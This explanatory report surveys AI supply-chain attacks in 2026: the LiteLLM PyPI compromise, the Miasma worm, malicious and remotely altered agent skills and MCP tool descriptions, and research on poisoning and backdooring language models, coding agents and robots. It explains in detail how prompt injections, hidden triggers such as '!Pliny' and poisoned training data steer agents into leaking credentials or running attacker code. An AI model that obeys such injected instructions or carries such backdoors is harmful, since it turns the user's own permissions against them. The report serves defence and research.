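In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), named three weaknesses in their own system. It did not fix which version of the Trivy scanner to use, so it ran the compromised one. All the build steps shared an environment, which gave Trivy access to information that only the release step needed. That information included credentials for publishing on PyPI, and those credentials were permanent. Dholakia and Jaff describe the breach's link to Trivy as their current understanding, while PyPI states it as fact.

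On 24 March 2026 the attackers used stolen credentials to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both uploads bypassed LiteLLM's build system. The public source code on GitHub remained clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that the malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the gateway. In 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, including during installation. A mistake in 1.82.8 made the code launch copies of itself until the computer froze. This exposed the attack when an engineer at FutureSearch, an AI company, investigated why a laptop had frozen. FutureSearch's transcript (2026) shows that the coding tool Cursor had started an add-on that depended on LiteLLM and downloaded the new version six minutes after its release.

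The attackers also tried to hinder the response. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that somebody used the LiteLLM owner's account to close the public warning on GitHub, and that hundreds of bots flooded the discussion.

### Exposure time and downloads

Published accounts disagree widely about how long people could download the two versions.

| Account | Length | How it arises |
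|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Its statement of how long the packages were live |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | From 10:39 to a quarantine at 11:25 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | From upload to quarantine |
| Integrity360 | 2 hours 59 minutes | From 10:39 to a quarantine at 13:38 |
| LiteLLM's warning to users | 5 hours 21 minutes | From 10:39 to 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted the files |

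PyPI's figure is the most credible, since PyPI imposed the quarantine itself. It received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, so it is very unlikely to have blocked the files after 40 or 46 minutes. The security company Integrity360's timeline (2026) also puts FutureSearch's discovery at 11:48, 23 minutes after the time FutureSearch gave for the quarantine. The five-hour figure probably comes from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), which warns anyone who installed the library before 16:00. That time is a cautious limit for people checking their computers and doesn't show how long the files were available.

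The number of downloads depends on the period counted. FutureSearch counted 46,996 in 46 minutes, whereas PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. These are about 1,020 and 780 downloads a minute, so the counts are compatible and the larger one is the total.

Fewer than 119,000 organisations were affected, possibly far fewer, because one build server can download the same package many times. Some of the downloads were of version 1.82.7, which did nothing unless a program loaded the gateway. Nobody has published a reliable count of victims.

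Exposure depended heavily on how developers had specified the dependency. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version and hash of each dependency, so a new release can't be installed without someone's approval. LiteLLM reports that customers who used its official gateway image were not affected because the image pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

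### What the LiteLLM attackers took

The malicious code searched for cloud and database passwords, keys for logging in to other computers, and credentials for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address resembling LiteLLM's. According to the security company HiddenLayer, the code also installed a program that stayed on the computer and regularly checked an outside server for more code to run. Where it found Kubernetes, it tried to install that program on every machine Kubernetes managed.

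None of these accounts reports a change to a model or to any AI system's answers. The recorded damage is theft and a lasting change to the infected computers. The lack of such reports is only moderate evidence that no AI system's behaviour changed, because victims were looking for stolen passwords and probably not for altered answers. A compromised gateway could alter answers, since an organisation's requests and the models' replies pass through it, and the program left behind could have fetched code to do this later.

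PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers, a system that gives a project's build workflow a short-lived publishing token, so there is no permanent token to steal. FutureSearch argues that this would have prevented the attack. It probably would have, because the attack was a direct upload with stolen credentials. But the compromised scanner was running inside the build system, where an attacker might have found a way to request a short-lived token. Dholakia and Jaff therefore also plan to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments. They plan to sign releases and wait before adopting new versions of dependencies, too.

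Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the same campaign reached the telephone-service library Telnyx. This time PyPI quarantined the files automatically after reports from trusted users, but doing so still took 3 hours 42 minutes, nearly half of which passed before anyone reported the files.

### Miasma

Miasma, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), appeared in June 2026. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, it descends from TeamPCP's earlier worm Mini Shai-Hulud, whose code the group had made public in May. Anyone could have adapted that code, so the similarity between the two worms doesn't by itself identify the attackers.

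Microsoft (2026) describes how Miasma spread through npm packages. When a developer or build server installed an infected package, a hidden program searched for credentials to GitHub, npm and the large cloud services. It then used them to publish infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained. The program also planted a decoy token and could delete the victim's home folder if someone used the token or cancelled it, which is normally the right response to a theft.

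Reports of the worm often treat three separate attacks as one. Only one of the three produced valid provenance, a signed record of how a package was built, including the source repository (where a project's code is stored), the version of the code and the build workflow.

| Date in 2026 | Attack | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package, on PyPI | Almost certainly none from Microsoft's build system |
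| 1 June | 96 malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages on npm | Valid for every version |
| 5 June | Malicious files in durabletask's repository on GitHub | Not applicable, since this was source code and not a published package |

The May attack used the older worm's infrastructure. Kurmi (2026) found in *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* that the attackers had uploaded the files directly, with no matching build in Microsoft's repository. Researchers at the security company Wiz concluded in *durabletask* that the attackers had got into a GitHub account and taken the publishing token from the repository's stored secrets.

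On 5 June somebody used the same contributor's account to add five files to the repository. Kurmi reports that the files ran the malicious program when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code. The first three are AI coding tools, and VS Code is a code editor with AI features. All four let a project include configuration files that run commands. SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code* notes that most such tools first ask whether to trust the project, but developers click through the question without reading it.

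GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories within 105 seconds that day. One contained a tool that other companies' systems fetched each time they installed new software on Microsoft's cloud, so those installations stopped working. GitHub may have disabled many of the 73 as a precaution, so TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* went beyond the evidence in treating them all as compromised. At the time, OpenSourceMalware called the connection between the wider shutdown and Miasma circumstantial. Microsoft later said it had restored the repositories and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded affected content, in a statement quoted in Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*.

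Unlike the LiteLLM attack, this family of worms targeted the behaviour of AI systems. The security company Tenable found that Mini Shai-Hulud searched developers' home folders for the configuration files of AI coding tools and rewrote them. These files tell an assistant what to do each time a developer opens a project. Rewriting them changes the assistant's features without changing the model's weights. Tenable based its finding on an analysis of the malicious code, which shows what the worm could do but not how many assistants it altered.

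The Miasma malware campaign continued after the Microsoft repositories came back. ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026) reports that on 24 June attackers used one maintainer's account to infect more than 20 package versions in under three seconds.

### Why the malicious packages had valid provenance

The Red Hat attack began when attackers took over a GitHub account that let them add code to the company's repositories. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the takeover to a malicious VS Code extension.

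SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* (2026) reconstructs how the attackers then published altered packages to npm. They created temporary branches (separate lines of work within a repository) and, on each one, replaced the normal build workflow with their own under the same file name. npm had a list of trusted workflows for these packages and checked the repository and file name, but not the branch. Both matched, so npm granted the right to publish. The worm then added its own code to the genuine packages and published them with new provenance.

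The malicious versions of Red Hat's packages had valid provenance records, and npm's checking command classed them as verified. Microsoft calls the signatures authentic but elsewhere calls the worm's provenance forged. The records were genuine, and they accurately described a build that Red Hat had never authorised.

The records contained enough information to expose the attack. They showed that the last clean version of one package came from the branch "main" and the next, malicious version from "oidc-4d5900f3". SafeDep's account indicates that all 96 versions came from such branches. If so, a rule that accepted only builds from "main" would have rejected them all. The rule wouldn't stop an attacker who could change "main" itself, so a project also needs a second person to approve changes there.

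Provenance is more useful against an attack like the one on LiteLLM. If LiteLLM had normally published with provenance and users had required it, the two direct uploads would have stood out because they had no record from its build system. Provenance is a weak defence once an attacker can run code inside the build system, though the record may still help investigators, as it helped SafeDep.

The damage to Red Hat's customers seems to have been limited. Microsoft warned that the infection could reach thousands of projects through dependencies. Red Hat found no infected versions in its products and said it did not expect customers to download the packages, which it had made for its own web console. Red Hat has an interest in finding that its customers were safe, but it also had access to its build records. Its system for publishing the console removes programs that run during installation,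 which would have blocked this version of the worm even if an infected package had reached that system.

A signature threshold like TUF's could have protected the packages earlier. If npm had required a second maintainer to sign each release with a key stored away from GitHub, the stolen account would not have been enough to publish anything. But releases would take longer, and many of the small projects that AI software depends on have only one maintainer.

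## Add-on tools and skills that change after installation

A lock file could have protected LiteLLM's users, but it offers less protection to people who install add-ons in AI agents. Most of these add-ons are written instructions, which may direct the agent to a web page that somebody can rewrite at any time. In 2026 a security company tested this kind of change on real users, and in a separate attack somebody turned popular add-ons into tools for stealing passwords and keys.

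### How an agent gains new abilities

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect an agent to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools for tasks such as searching files or sending messages. It may run on the user's computer or on somebody else's. It gives the agent each tool's name, description and accepted inputs.

A skill is a folder that teaches an agent how to do a particular task. Anthropic announced the format in October 2025, according to daily.dev. HiddenLayer describes the main file as a header with the skill's name, description and requirements, followed by instructions in ordinary text. The folder can also contain scripts, but *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found that 88.5% of the 31,132 skills it examined consisted of instructions alone. A plugin is a package that can combine skills, tool servers and other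 extensions, so that a user installs them together.

Suppose the owner of the home robot finds a skill for watering plants in a registry, a public catalogue of add-ons.

| Stage | Text that enters the model's input | Code that gains permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Usually none | Any program that runs during installation |
| Start of a session | The skill's name and description | None |
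| The owner asks the robot to water the plants | The full instructions | Scripts and commands that the model chooses to run |
| The instructions refer to an online plant guide | The guide as it reads that day | Any commands that the model writes after reading it |

A skill's scripts and commands normally run with all of the agent's permissions. Unit 42, a security research group, points out that no barrier keeps a skill from using the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to. For example, if the robot can unlock the front door, the plant skill probably can too.

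An MCP server's tool descriptions enter the model's input at the start, and the result of each call enters later. A server on the user's computer has whatever permissions the user gave it. A remote server runs on its operator's machine and receives the data the agent sends.

### What the user approves

A person who installs an add-on usually sees a name, a short description and perhaps a popularity count. An MCP tool's description is also part of the model's input, so it can contain a prompt injection, and the user may never see the full text. Chu describes how a malicious server that looks legitimate to the agent can steal data through instructions hidden in its tool descriptions. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, notes that MCP servers declare their inputs and outputs but not the resources they will use, so a server described as a file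 search tool may also run commands.

A tool's description can also change, because the agent fetches the server's list of tools again in later sessions. In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in the laboratory with a tool that at first offered a fact of the day. After the user approved it, the server supplied a new description that led the agent to leak the user's WhatsApp messages.

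A skill's files stay the same until someone updates them, but a web page that the skill mentions can change without any update to the skill. For this reason, Anthropic warns in its documentation about skills that fetch outside content.

### The brand-landingpage test

The security company AIR tested this weakness with a skill called brand-landingpage, which AIR presented as a way to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of AIR published the results on 22 June 2026 as *The Story of Skills*. AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, a measure of popularity on GitHub. It was added within days, so it appeared under a popular project's name. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

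Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the file and found no malicious line in it. Its instructions were for the agent to treat the Stitch documentation as the "ground truth", install the software if it was missing, and avoid bothering the user with technical details. Hoppe notes that an honest author would write much the same for a new product. The only thing wrong was the documentation's address, which belonged to AIR rather than Google.

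At first the address led to Google's real documentation. Every scanner that AIR tried passed the skill, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an automated audit from 23 April, noted the outside link but described it as the vendor's own domain and the installation as standard procedure. Gen Agent Trust Hub passed the skill again on 2 May.

Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a criminal's script could have read files or entered internal systems that the agent could reach. Because this was a field experiment on real users, it is stronger evidence that people will install such a skill than a laboratory demonstration would be.

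The size of the experiment is less certain. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR counted agents by the addresses that came back and put the total at about 26,000. Antipov (2026), in *26 000 ИИ-агентов скачали «полезный инструмент»* ("26,000 AI agents downloaded a 'useful tool'"), gives the same number, but as AIR's estimate of how many agents installed the skill. Installing the skill is different from running the script, and many people install a free tool without using it.

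The registry's page, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), lists 27,500 installs, which allows a rough check. If 26,000 agents from that group ran the script, about 95% of the installs led to an agent following the replaced page. That seems too high for a tool that people found through an advert, although some users may have installed it without going through skills.sh. The number of installs is therefore plausible, but far fewer agents may have run the script. No outsider has confirmed how many did, and AIR used the report to promote its own managed marketplace for skills.

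Whatever the total, AIR changed what the skill did without changing any files on users' computers. If AIR had then restored the original page, an investigator would have needed the agent's logs or network records to find out what had happened.

### Links that change hands

In September, Hoppe found that the skill was still in the GitHub collection. Its behaviour depends on whoever owns the documentation domain, and someone else can register that domain if the owner stops paying for it.

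AIR later investigated this problem under the name SkillJacking. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* describes 925 live skills that relied on dead links. AIR registered the abandoned addresses and, according to Sequoia, gained control of about 134,000 agents that had installed the skills. Sequoia invests in AIR, so its account isn't independent. Also, an installed skill that points to AIR's server doesn't prove that the agent would have obeyed every instruction it received. The skills' developers may have done nothing worse than forget to check a link.

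A link can also be unsafe from the start. Programmers often put made-up web addresses in their examples, and anyone can register any that are unregistered. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found such domains in 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub. The domains sent some visitors to scams but hid this from others, so a reviewer who opened the link might have seen nothing suspicious.

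### How many skills are dangerous?

*Agent Skills in the Wild* found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the 31,132 skills it examined. The study collected 42,447 skills from two registries, then removed duplicates and unsuitable entries. It scanned the rest for 14 vulnerability patterns with a tool called SkillScan, which combines static analysis (searching the files for risky patterns without running them) with a language model that interprets the text.

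Bhardwaj gives SkillScan's precision as 86.7%, meaning that about 87 of every 100 skills it flags really have a vulnerability. If that holds for the whole collection, the confirmed share is

26.1% × 0.867 ≈ 22.6%

Counting the vulnerable skills that SkillScan missed would raise the share again, so about a quarter is a reasonable estimate if one accepts the study's definition of a vulnerability.

That definition doesn't require bad intentions. The security company Snyk, which published its own scan of skills, has one category for skills that fetch untrusted content, such as social media posts. A skill written in good faith to summarise posts belongs there, because a stranger could put a prompt injection in a post. Another category covers passwords and keys written into a skill, which Snyk says may be there by accident or on purpose. A skill can also be malicious without an obvious flaw, as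 AIR's was designed to be.

Counts of malicious skills are much lower and more variable. Koi Security examined ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, during the ClawHavoc attack, which began in late January 2026. In the attack, criminals published hundreds of skills that installed a program for stealing credentials. The table uses Bhardwaj's figures for Koi Security's counts and for a wider scan.

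| What researchers counted | Skills examined | Found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills with a vulnerability, two registries | 31,132 | About 8,100 | 26.1% |
| Malicious skills on ClawHub during ClawHavoc | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Malicious skills on ClawHub by mid-February | Over 10,700 | 824 | Under 7.7% |
| Confirmed malicious skills, several platforms | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

Bhardwaj treats the last study as support for the 26.1% figure, but that study counted malicious skills rather than skills with vulnerabilities. The two studies are compatible, and together they suggest that flawed skills are far more common than malicious ones.

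The high share of malicious skills on ClawHub comes mostly from one campaign, ClawHavoc, which accounted for 335 of the 341. Of the other 2,522 skills, only 6 were malicious, or about 0.24%, which is close to the figure for the wider scan. A user's risk therefore depends heavily on whether someone is attacking that registry at the time, and an average over many months can hide this.

### The Paperclip campaign

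In July 2026 an attacker published skills under the name of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and changed them afterwards. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs this attack on Paperclip's users. On 2 July the attacker copied the whole project to GitHub under an almost identical organisation name. Three days later the copy's skills appeared on skills.sh, still identical to the originals, and one already had 2,264 installs.

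On 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup guide in seven places. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and included an instruction to open the guide only if the agent had to install or start Paperclip. In the guide, the attacker presented their own copy as the only supported version and instructed the agent to fetch and run a program. The program searched up to 127 places on a computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, then sent what it found to the attacker.

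Splitting instructions among several files is normal because it keeps the model's input short. Here it also meant that anyone who read only a skill's main file would have found nothing wrong. Some skills contained no malicious guide but directed the agent to another skill that contained one.

The skills remained available for 22 days after the change and repeatedly appeared on the registry's list of trending skills. By 2 August their install counters totalled more than 1.7 million, but one person could account for several installs. Several skills had counters near 300,000, so if users generally installed the whole family together, there were perhaps 300,000 installations, including repeats. Many agents would also never have opened the setup guide. Zenity Labs received the working credential stealer when it ran the skills in tests, but it doesn't know how many victims there were.

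The same attacker also published two Python packages, and researchers reported one within two hours and the other within one. PyPI's users have years of practice finding malicious packages, and skill registries evidently lack an equally fast system for catching malicious skills. GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity Labs reporting them. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users still had to delete the copies on their own machines.

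### Which defences a remote change defeats

The Paperclip attacker changed the skill's files, Invariant Labs changed a tool's description, and AIR changed only a web page. A defence that works against one of these changes may fail against another.

| Defence | Skill files change | Tool description changes | Only a remote page changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the approved files | Detects it | Detects it if the hash covers the description | Misses it |
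| New approval for a changed description | Misses it if the description stays the same | Detects it | Misses it |
| Registry scan at publication | Misses it without a new scan | Misses it without a new scan | Usually misses it |
| Permission list | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Formal check | Needs a new check | Needs a new check | Helps only if software enforces the declared limits |

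A hash would have protected someone who approved the Paperclip skills before 11 July and rejected later versions. Bhardwaj describes MCPShield, a tool that records hashes of MCP server configurations in a lock file to detect unauthorised edits. But the user of a remote MCP server has no copy of the program to hash, and the operator can change what a tool does without changing its name, description or configuration.

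The agent's software could also save a copy of each web page that a skill needs and ask for approval when the page changes. This would have stopped AIR's replacement page. But documentation for a new product may change every week, and users would soon approve the requests without reading them. A company could instead have one person review changes for all its employees.

Permission lists can protect a system without detecting an attack. A skill for building web pages doesn't need the keys to a company's servers, and an agent that can't read those keys can't leak them, whatever instructions the page contains. But brand-landingpage did need to read documentation, install software and run commands, and an attacker needs much the same abilities. A list of permitted websites would have been more useful, since it could have included Google's site and excluded AIR's.

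The skill format has an "allowed-tools" field, which daily.dev describes as experimental. The skill's author fills it in, so if the agent treats it as a list of tools that it may use without asking, the field gives a malicious author more freedom. The user or employer should set the limits on what a skill can do, and software outside the model, such as a sandbox, should enforce them.

Scanners, like filters for prompt injection, work less well against attackers who adapt. The security company Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. After the attacks in early 2026, ClawHub added the malware-scanning service VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. That is a small number for a registry that held over 70,000 skills by June, though Unit 42 may not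 have found them all. Running more than one scanner probably helps, because Antipov reports that most suspicious skills set off only one.

Formal checks try to prove what a skill cannot do. Bhardwaj's SkillFortify assigns each skill a level of access to each resource, from none through reading and writing to full control. A certified skill is proven not to exceed the access it declares, as long as it fits the model's assumptions. In a test on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, SkillFortify detected 250 of the malicious skills and raised no false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 96.15%. Bhardwaj also reports that tracing how data moved through the skills found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed.

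The proof does not show whether a skill misuses the access it declares. If brand-landingpage declares that it will fetch pages and run commands, AIR's replacement page stays within that declaration. SkillFortify would then need narrower limits and software that enforces them while the skill runs. Bhardwaj offers a design for such software.

Hoppe's preferred defence is for users to write their own skills. This is more practical than writing their own ordinary software, because the average skill in *Agent Skills in the Wild* had only 287 lines. A home-made skill that links to outside instructions still has the same weakness as AIR's, but users can avoid this by putting the instructions in the skill's folder.

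## Poisoned training data and altered models

A person who writes all their own skills still relies on a model that somebody else trained. An attacker can change that model's behaviour through poisoning, which means planting chosen examples in its training data. They can also tamper with the finished model or with an adapter, a small set of added weights that fits a general model to a particular job. Or they can alter the weights in a computer's memory while the model runs, without changing the files. Researchers have demonstrated each of these attacks in the laboratory, but there is very little public evidence that criminals have used them to change an AI system's behaviour. People have, however, used model files to deliver ordinary malicious software.

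### How training creates a backdoor

During training, a program compares the model's output with the right answer for each example and computes a number, the loss, that grows with the difference. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. To create a backdoor, an attacker adds examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour they want. The program now looks for weights that minimise

average of L(f(x), y) + average of L(f(x + t), y′)

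Here f(x) is the model's output for the input x, L is the loss, y is the correct answer, t is the trigger and y′ is the answer the attacker wants. The first average is over the clean examples and the second is over the triggered ones. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) used an objective of this form to attack robots, and most other attacks in this section use variations of it.

Poisoned training examples need not conflict much with clean ones. Suppose a home robot's training data includes many requests to open the front door, all paired with asking for the owner's code. An attacker adds some requests that contain the phrase "as we agreed" and pairs these with opening the door at once. The model can fit both sets of examples by opening the door when the phrase appears and asking for the code when it doesn't.

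Ordinary tests measure only how a backdoored model behaves without its trigger, because the testers' requests don't contain it. Testers are also very unlikely to find the trigger by chance. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, so someone who tried a million of them would have a 0.04% chance of finding a particular two-token trigger. Microsoft found that backdoors often respond to partial or garbled triggers too, which improves these odds.

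### How few documents it takes

Developers collect much of a language model's initial training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack worked on models of every size they trained from scratch (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights). Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. With 100 documents, the attack was unreliable.

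Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text. These models had about 20 tokens of training data for each weight. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so their share was

420,000 ÷ 12 billion ≈ 0.0035% for the smallest model

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% for the largest

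The attack still worked when the share of poisoned documents in the training data fell by a factor of more than 20. A likely reason is that the trigger appeared only in those documents, so nothing in the added clean text contradicted them.

Gibberish is a malfunction that users would notice at once, and it is probably easier to teach a model than a harmful action. The largest model tested was small by commercial standards. The experiment also did not establish whether the backdoor would persist through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

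Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, fills part of this gap. Zhang trained models of up to 4 billion weights on poisoned text, then turned them into agents using only clean data. When 0.1% of the initial training data was poisoned, the largest agent ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time after the trigger appeared. That proportion of poisoned data is roughly 600 times what the 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-weight model's training data. In a collection of a trillion tokens, 0.1% would be a billion tokens, which would be hard to plant unnoticed. The attack still worked some of the time at 0.0005%, or five million tokens in a collection that size, which is much more practical. It also worked better on larger models.

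The closest thing to a case outside the laboratory seems to have been an accident. Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator filled the social network X with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safety rules. xAI trained its Grok 4 model on data from X, and afterwards a user could remove its safeguards by typing "!Pliny". Grok can also search X while it answers, so training may not fully explain this.

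There is less evidence for deliberate poisoning. Banerjee looked at the Pravda network, about 150 Russian websites with millions of articles designed for AI companies' web crawlers. He found no good evidence that its articles had changed a model through training.

### Poisoning an agent's lessons

A company that wants an agent for its own website or tools usually fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. These examples are step-by-step recordings of tasks, which the company may buy or have a stronger "teacher" agent produce by working on real web pages.

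In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) attacked this process in three ways. They put altered recordings into the training data, hid prompt injections in the pages and tools that a teacher used, and fine-tuned a model that already had a backdoor. The trigger was meant to make the finished agent send private information to an outside server. The researchers tested the agents on τ-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and WebArena, a set of tasks on websites.

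| What the attacker poisoned | Share poisoned | Success, customer service | Success, websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings in the training data | 2.5% and 1% | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| Pages and tools used by the teacher | 5% and 2.3% | 100% | 91.7% |
| The base model, before clean fine-tuning | 50% and 25% of its earlier data | Over 90% | 100% |

On customer-service tasks, the attack had no effect with 40 altered recordings, but it worked 1% of the time with 80 and 97% of the time with 100. A filter that removed a fifth of the altered recordings could therefore stop an attacker who had supplied barely enough, but the attacker could supply more.

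Poisoning the teacher's surroundings is probably the most worrying of these attacks, because the attacker doesn't need access to the company's data or its model. The trigger was the text of an injection that had worked on the teacher. Before fine-tuning, the student models already followed that text 17% of the time in customer service and 41% of the time on websites. Fine-tuning gave them a lasting tendency to follow it almost every time.

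Larger models were no safer. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion weights and over 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The choice of trigger mattered more than model size. On websites, a trigger made of ordinary words worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length worked only 8.4% of the time. The poisoned agents completed about as many normal tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a company that checked only their performance would not have noticed the poisoning.

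### Backdoors in coding agents

Many developers download open-weight models, whose weights anyone can copy and modify, and run them as coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security teams published in November, warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with that report, measured how well an attack of this kind works.

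In that study, the trigger could arrive in a file or search result that the agent read. The model then produced a tool call in the standard format, which ran with the user's permissions. The attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time in tests on two models and three coding programs.

Fine-tuning on poisoned data made the models worse at coding, so Syros and colleagues followed it with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This restored most or all of the lost ability and left the backdoor in place. Some of the poisoned models scored higher than the clean original on standard tests, so a developer who picked a model by score alone might pick one with the backdoor.

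The small shares of poisoned data that were enough in the other experiments don't work for every backdoor. In one of the *Kerkoporta* settings, shares of up to 10% produced no successful attacks under conditions that differed from the training examples. The attack also almost always failed unless the poisoned examples included written reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger. Defenders could therefore use a program to monitor the agent's reasoning for such remarks.

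An attacker may not need to train a model to plant a backdoor in it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons, small units of calculation inside a model, can make a capable agent carry out a hidden command. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) calls the technique Lazarus. Microsoft also found that leading AI agents could identify the edited weights as abnormal. A backdoor created by training is probably harder to find this way, because training makes small changes to many weights.

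### Robots that fail on cue

A manufacturer can run one large language model on a server for all its robots and give each robot a soft prompt. This is a short series of learned numbers that is sent with every request and steers the model towards that robot's job. Al Nahian and colleagues put their backdoor in the soft prompt and left the model on the server unaltered, so an engineer who examined the model would not have found the backdoor.

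The researchers poisoned 10% of the training examples, using invented trigger words such as "herical". Across seven language models, a trigger led to a plan containing every harmful step 97.3% to 100% of the time. Without a trigger, the models wrote correct, harmless plans at least 99.4% of the time. These percentages describe written plans, not movements. The researchers also ran plans for normal tasks in a household simulator, where the poisoned planners did slightly better on average than clean ones, although they did much better on some tasks and much worse on others.

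The researchers then tested a real robot, an arm on a wheeled base, in front of a table with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand. Someone asked it to serve an apple and added the trigger word. The resulting plan was to put the apple on a cutting board, pick up the knife and cut the hand. This single staged demonstration, which has no success rate, shows that a robot can carry out such a plan but gives little evidence of how reliably it would.

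Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TrapVLA*, wanted failures that look like accidents. They attacked vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and an instruction directly into movements. If the instruction began with "From the robot's perspective," the gripper closed too early. Other harmless-looking phrases made the robot grasp beside the object, drop it early or release it in the wrong place. An attack counted as successful only if

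|d − Δ| < γ

where d is the gripper's displacement from the correct position when it opened or closed, Δ is the displacement the attacker had chosen, and γ is a small tolerance.

This behaviour is hard to teach because the phrase is present throughout the task, while only a short part of the movement changes. In one example, only 23 actions differed from the normal ones. Ordinary poisoning therefore often taught the model to ignore the phrase. Liu and colleagues added a term to the training objective that compares the model's movements with and without the trigger. It lowers the loss when the chosen difference appears at the right moment and raises it when the movements differ at other times.

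| Study and setting | Attack success | Normal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *MuTRAP*, written plans | 97.3% to 100% | At least 99.4% correct and harmless |
| *MuTRAP*, real robot with a toy hand | One demonstration | – |
| *TrapVLA*, LIBERO simulator | 81.0% to 99.4% | 87.2% to 98.8%, against 94.5% to 99.0% for clean models |
| *TrapVLA*, real arm | 93.3% to 100% | 93.3% and 100%, against 96.7% and 100% for clean models |

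The real robot arm moved an eggplant and a cup, with 30 trials for each task and condition. This is good evidence that the backdoor works outside a simulator, at least on two simple tasks, but even 30 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 90%.

The poisoned arm failed one more normal trial than the clean one, which could easily be chance. In simulation, the loss was larger in some cases, with one model's success on long tasks falling from 96.0% to 87.2%. A buyer could detect a drop of that size with a few hundred trials, but only by comparing the model with a clean version.

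Replacing a word in the trigger phrase with a synonym lowered the backdoor's success rate by only 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points overall. An owner might therefore set off the backdoor by accident, and would probably mistake the result for clumsiness in the robot.

### Model files that run code

A model file ought to contain only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but files in Python's pickle format, which developers have long used for models, contain steps for rebuilding an object, which can include function calls. A program that loads the file carries out these steps, so a tampered file can run an attacker's code before the model is used. Microsoft treats such code as conventional malware and recommends scanning model files for it.

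Scanners can miss malicious models. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that the site's scanner had not flagged. ReversingLabs thought they were probably a trial of the technique. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion in July 2026.

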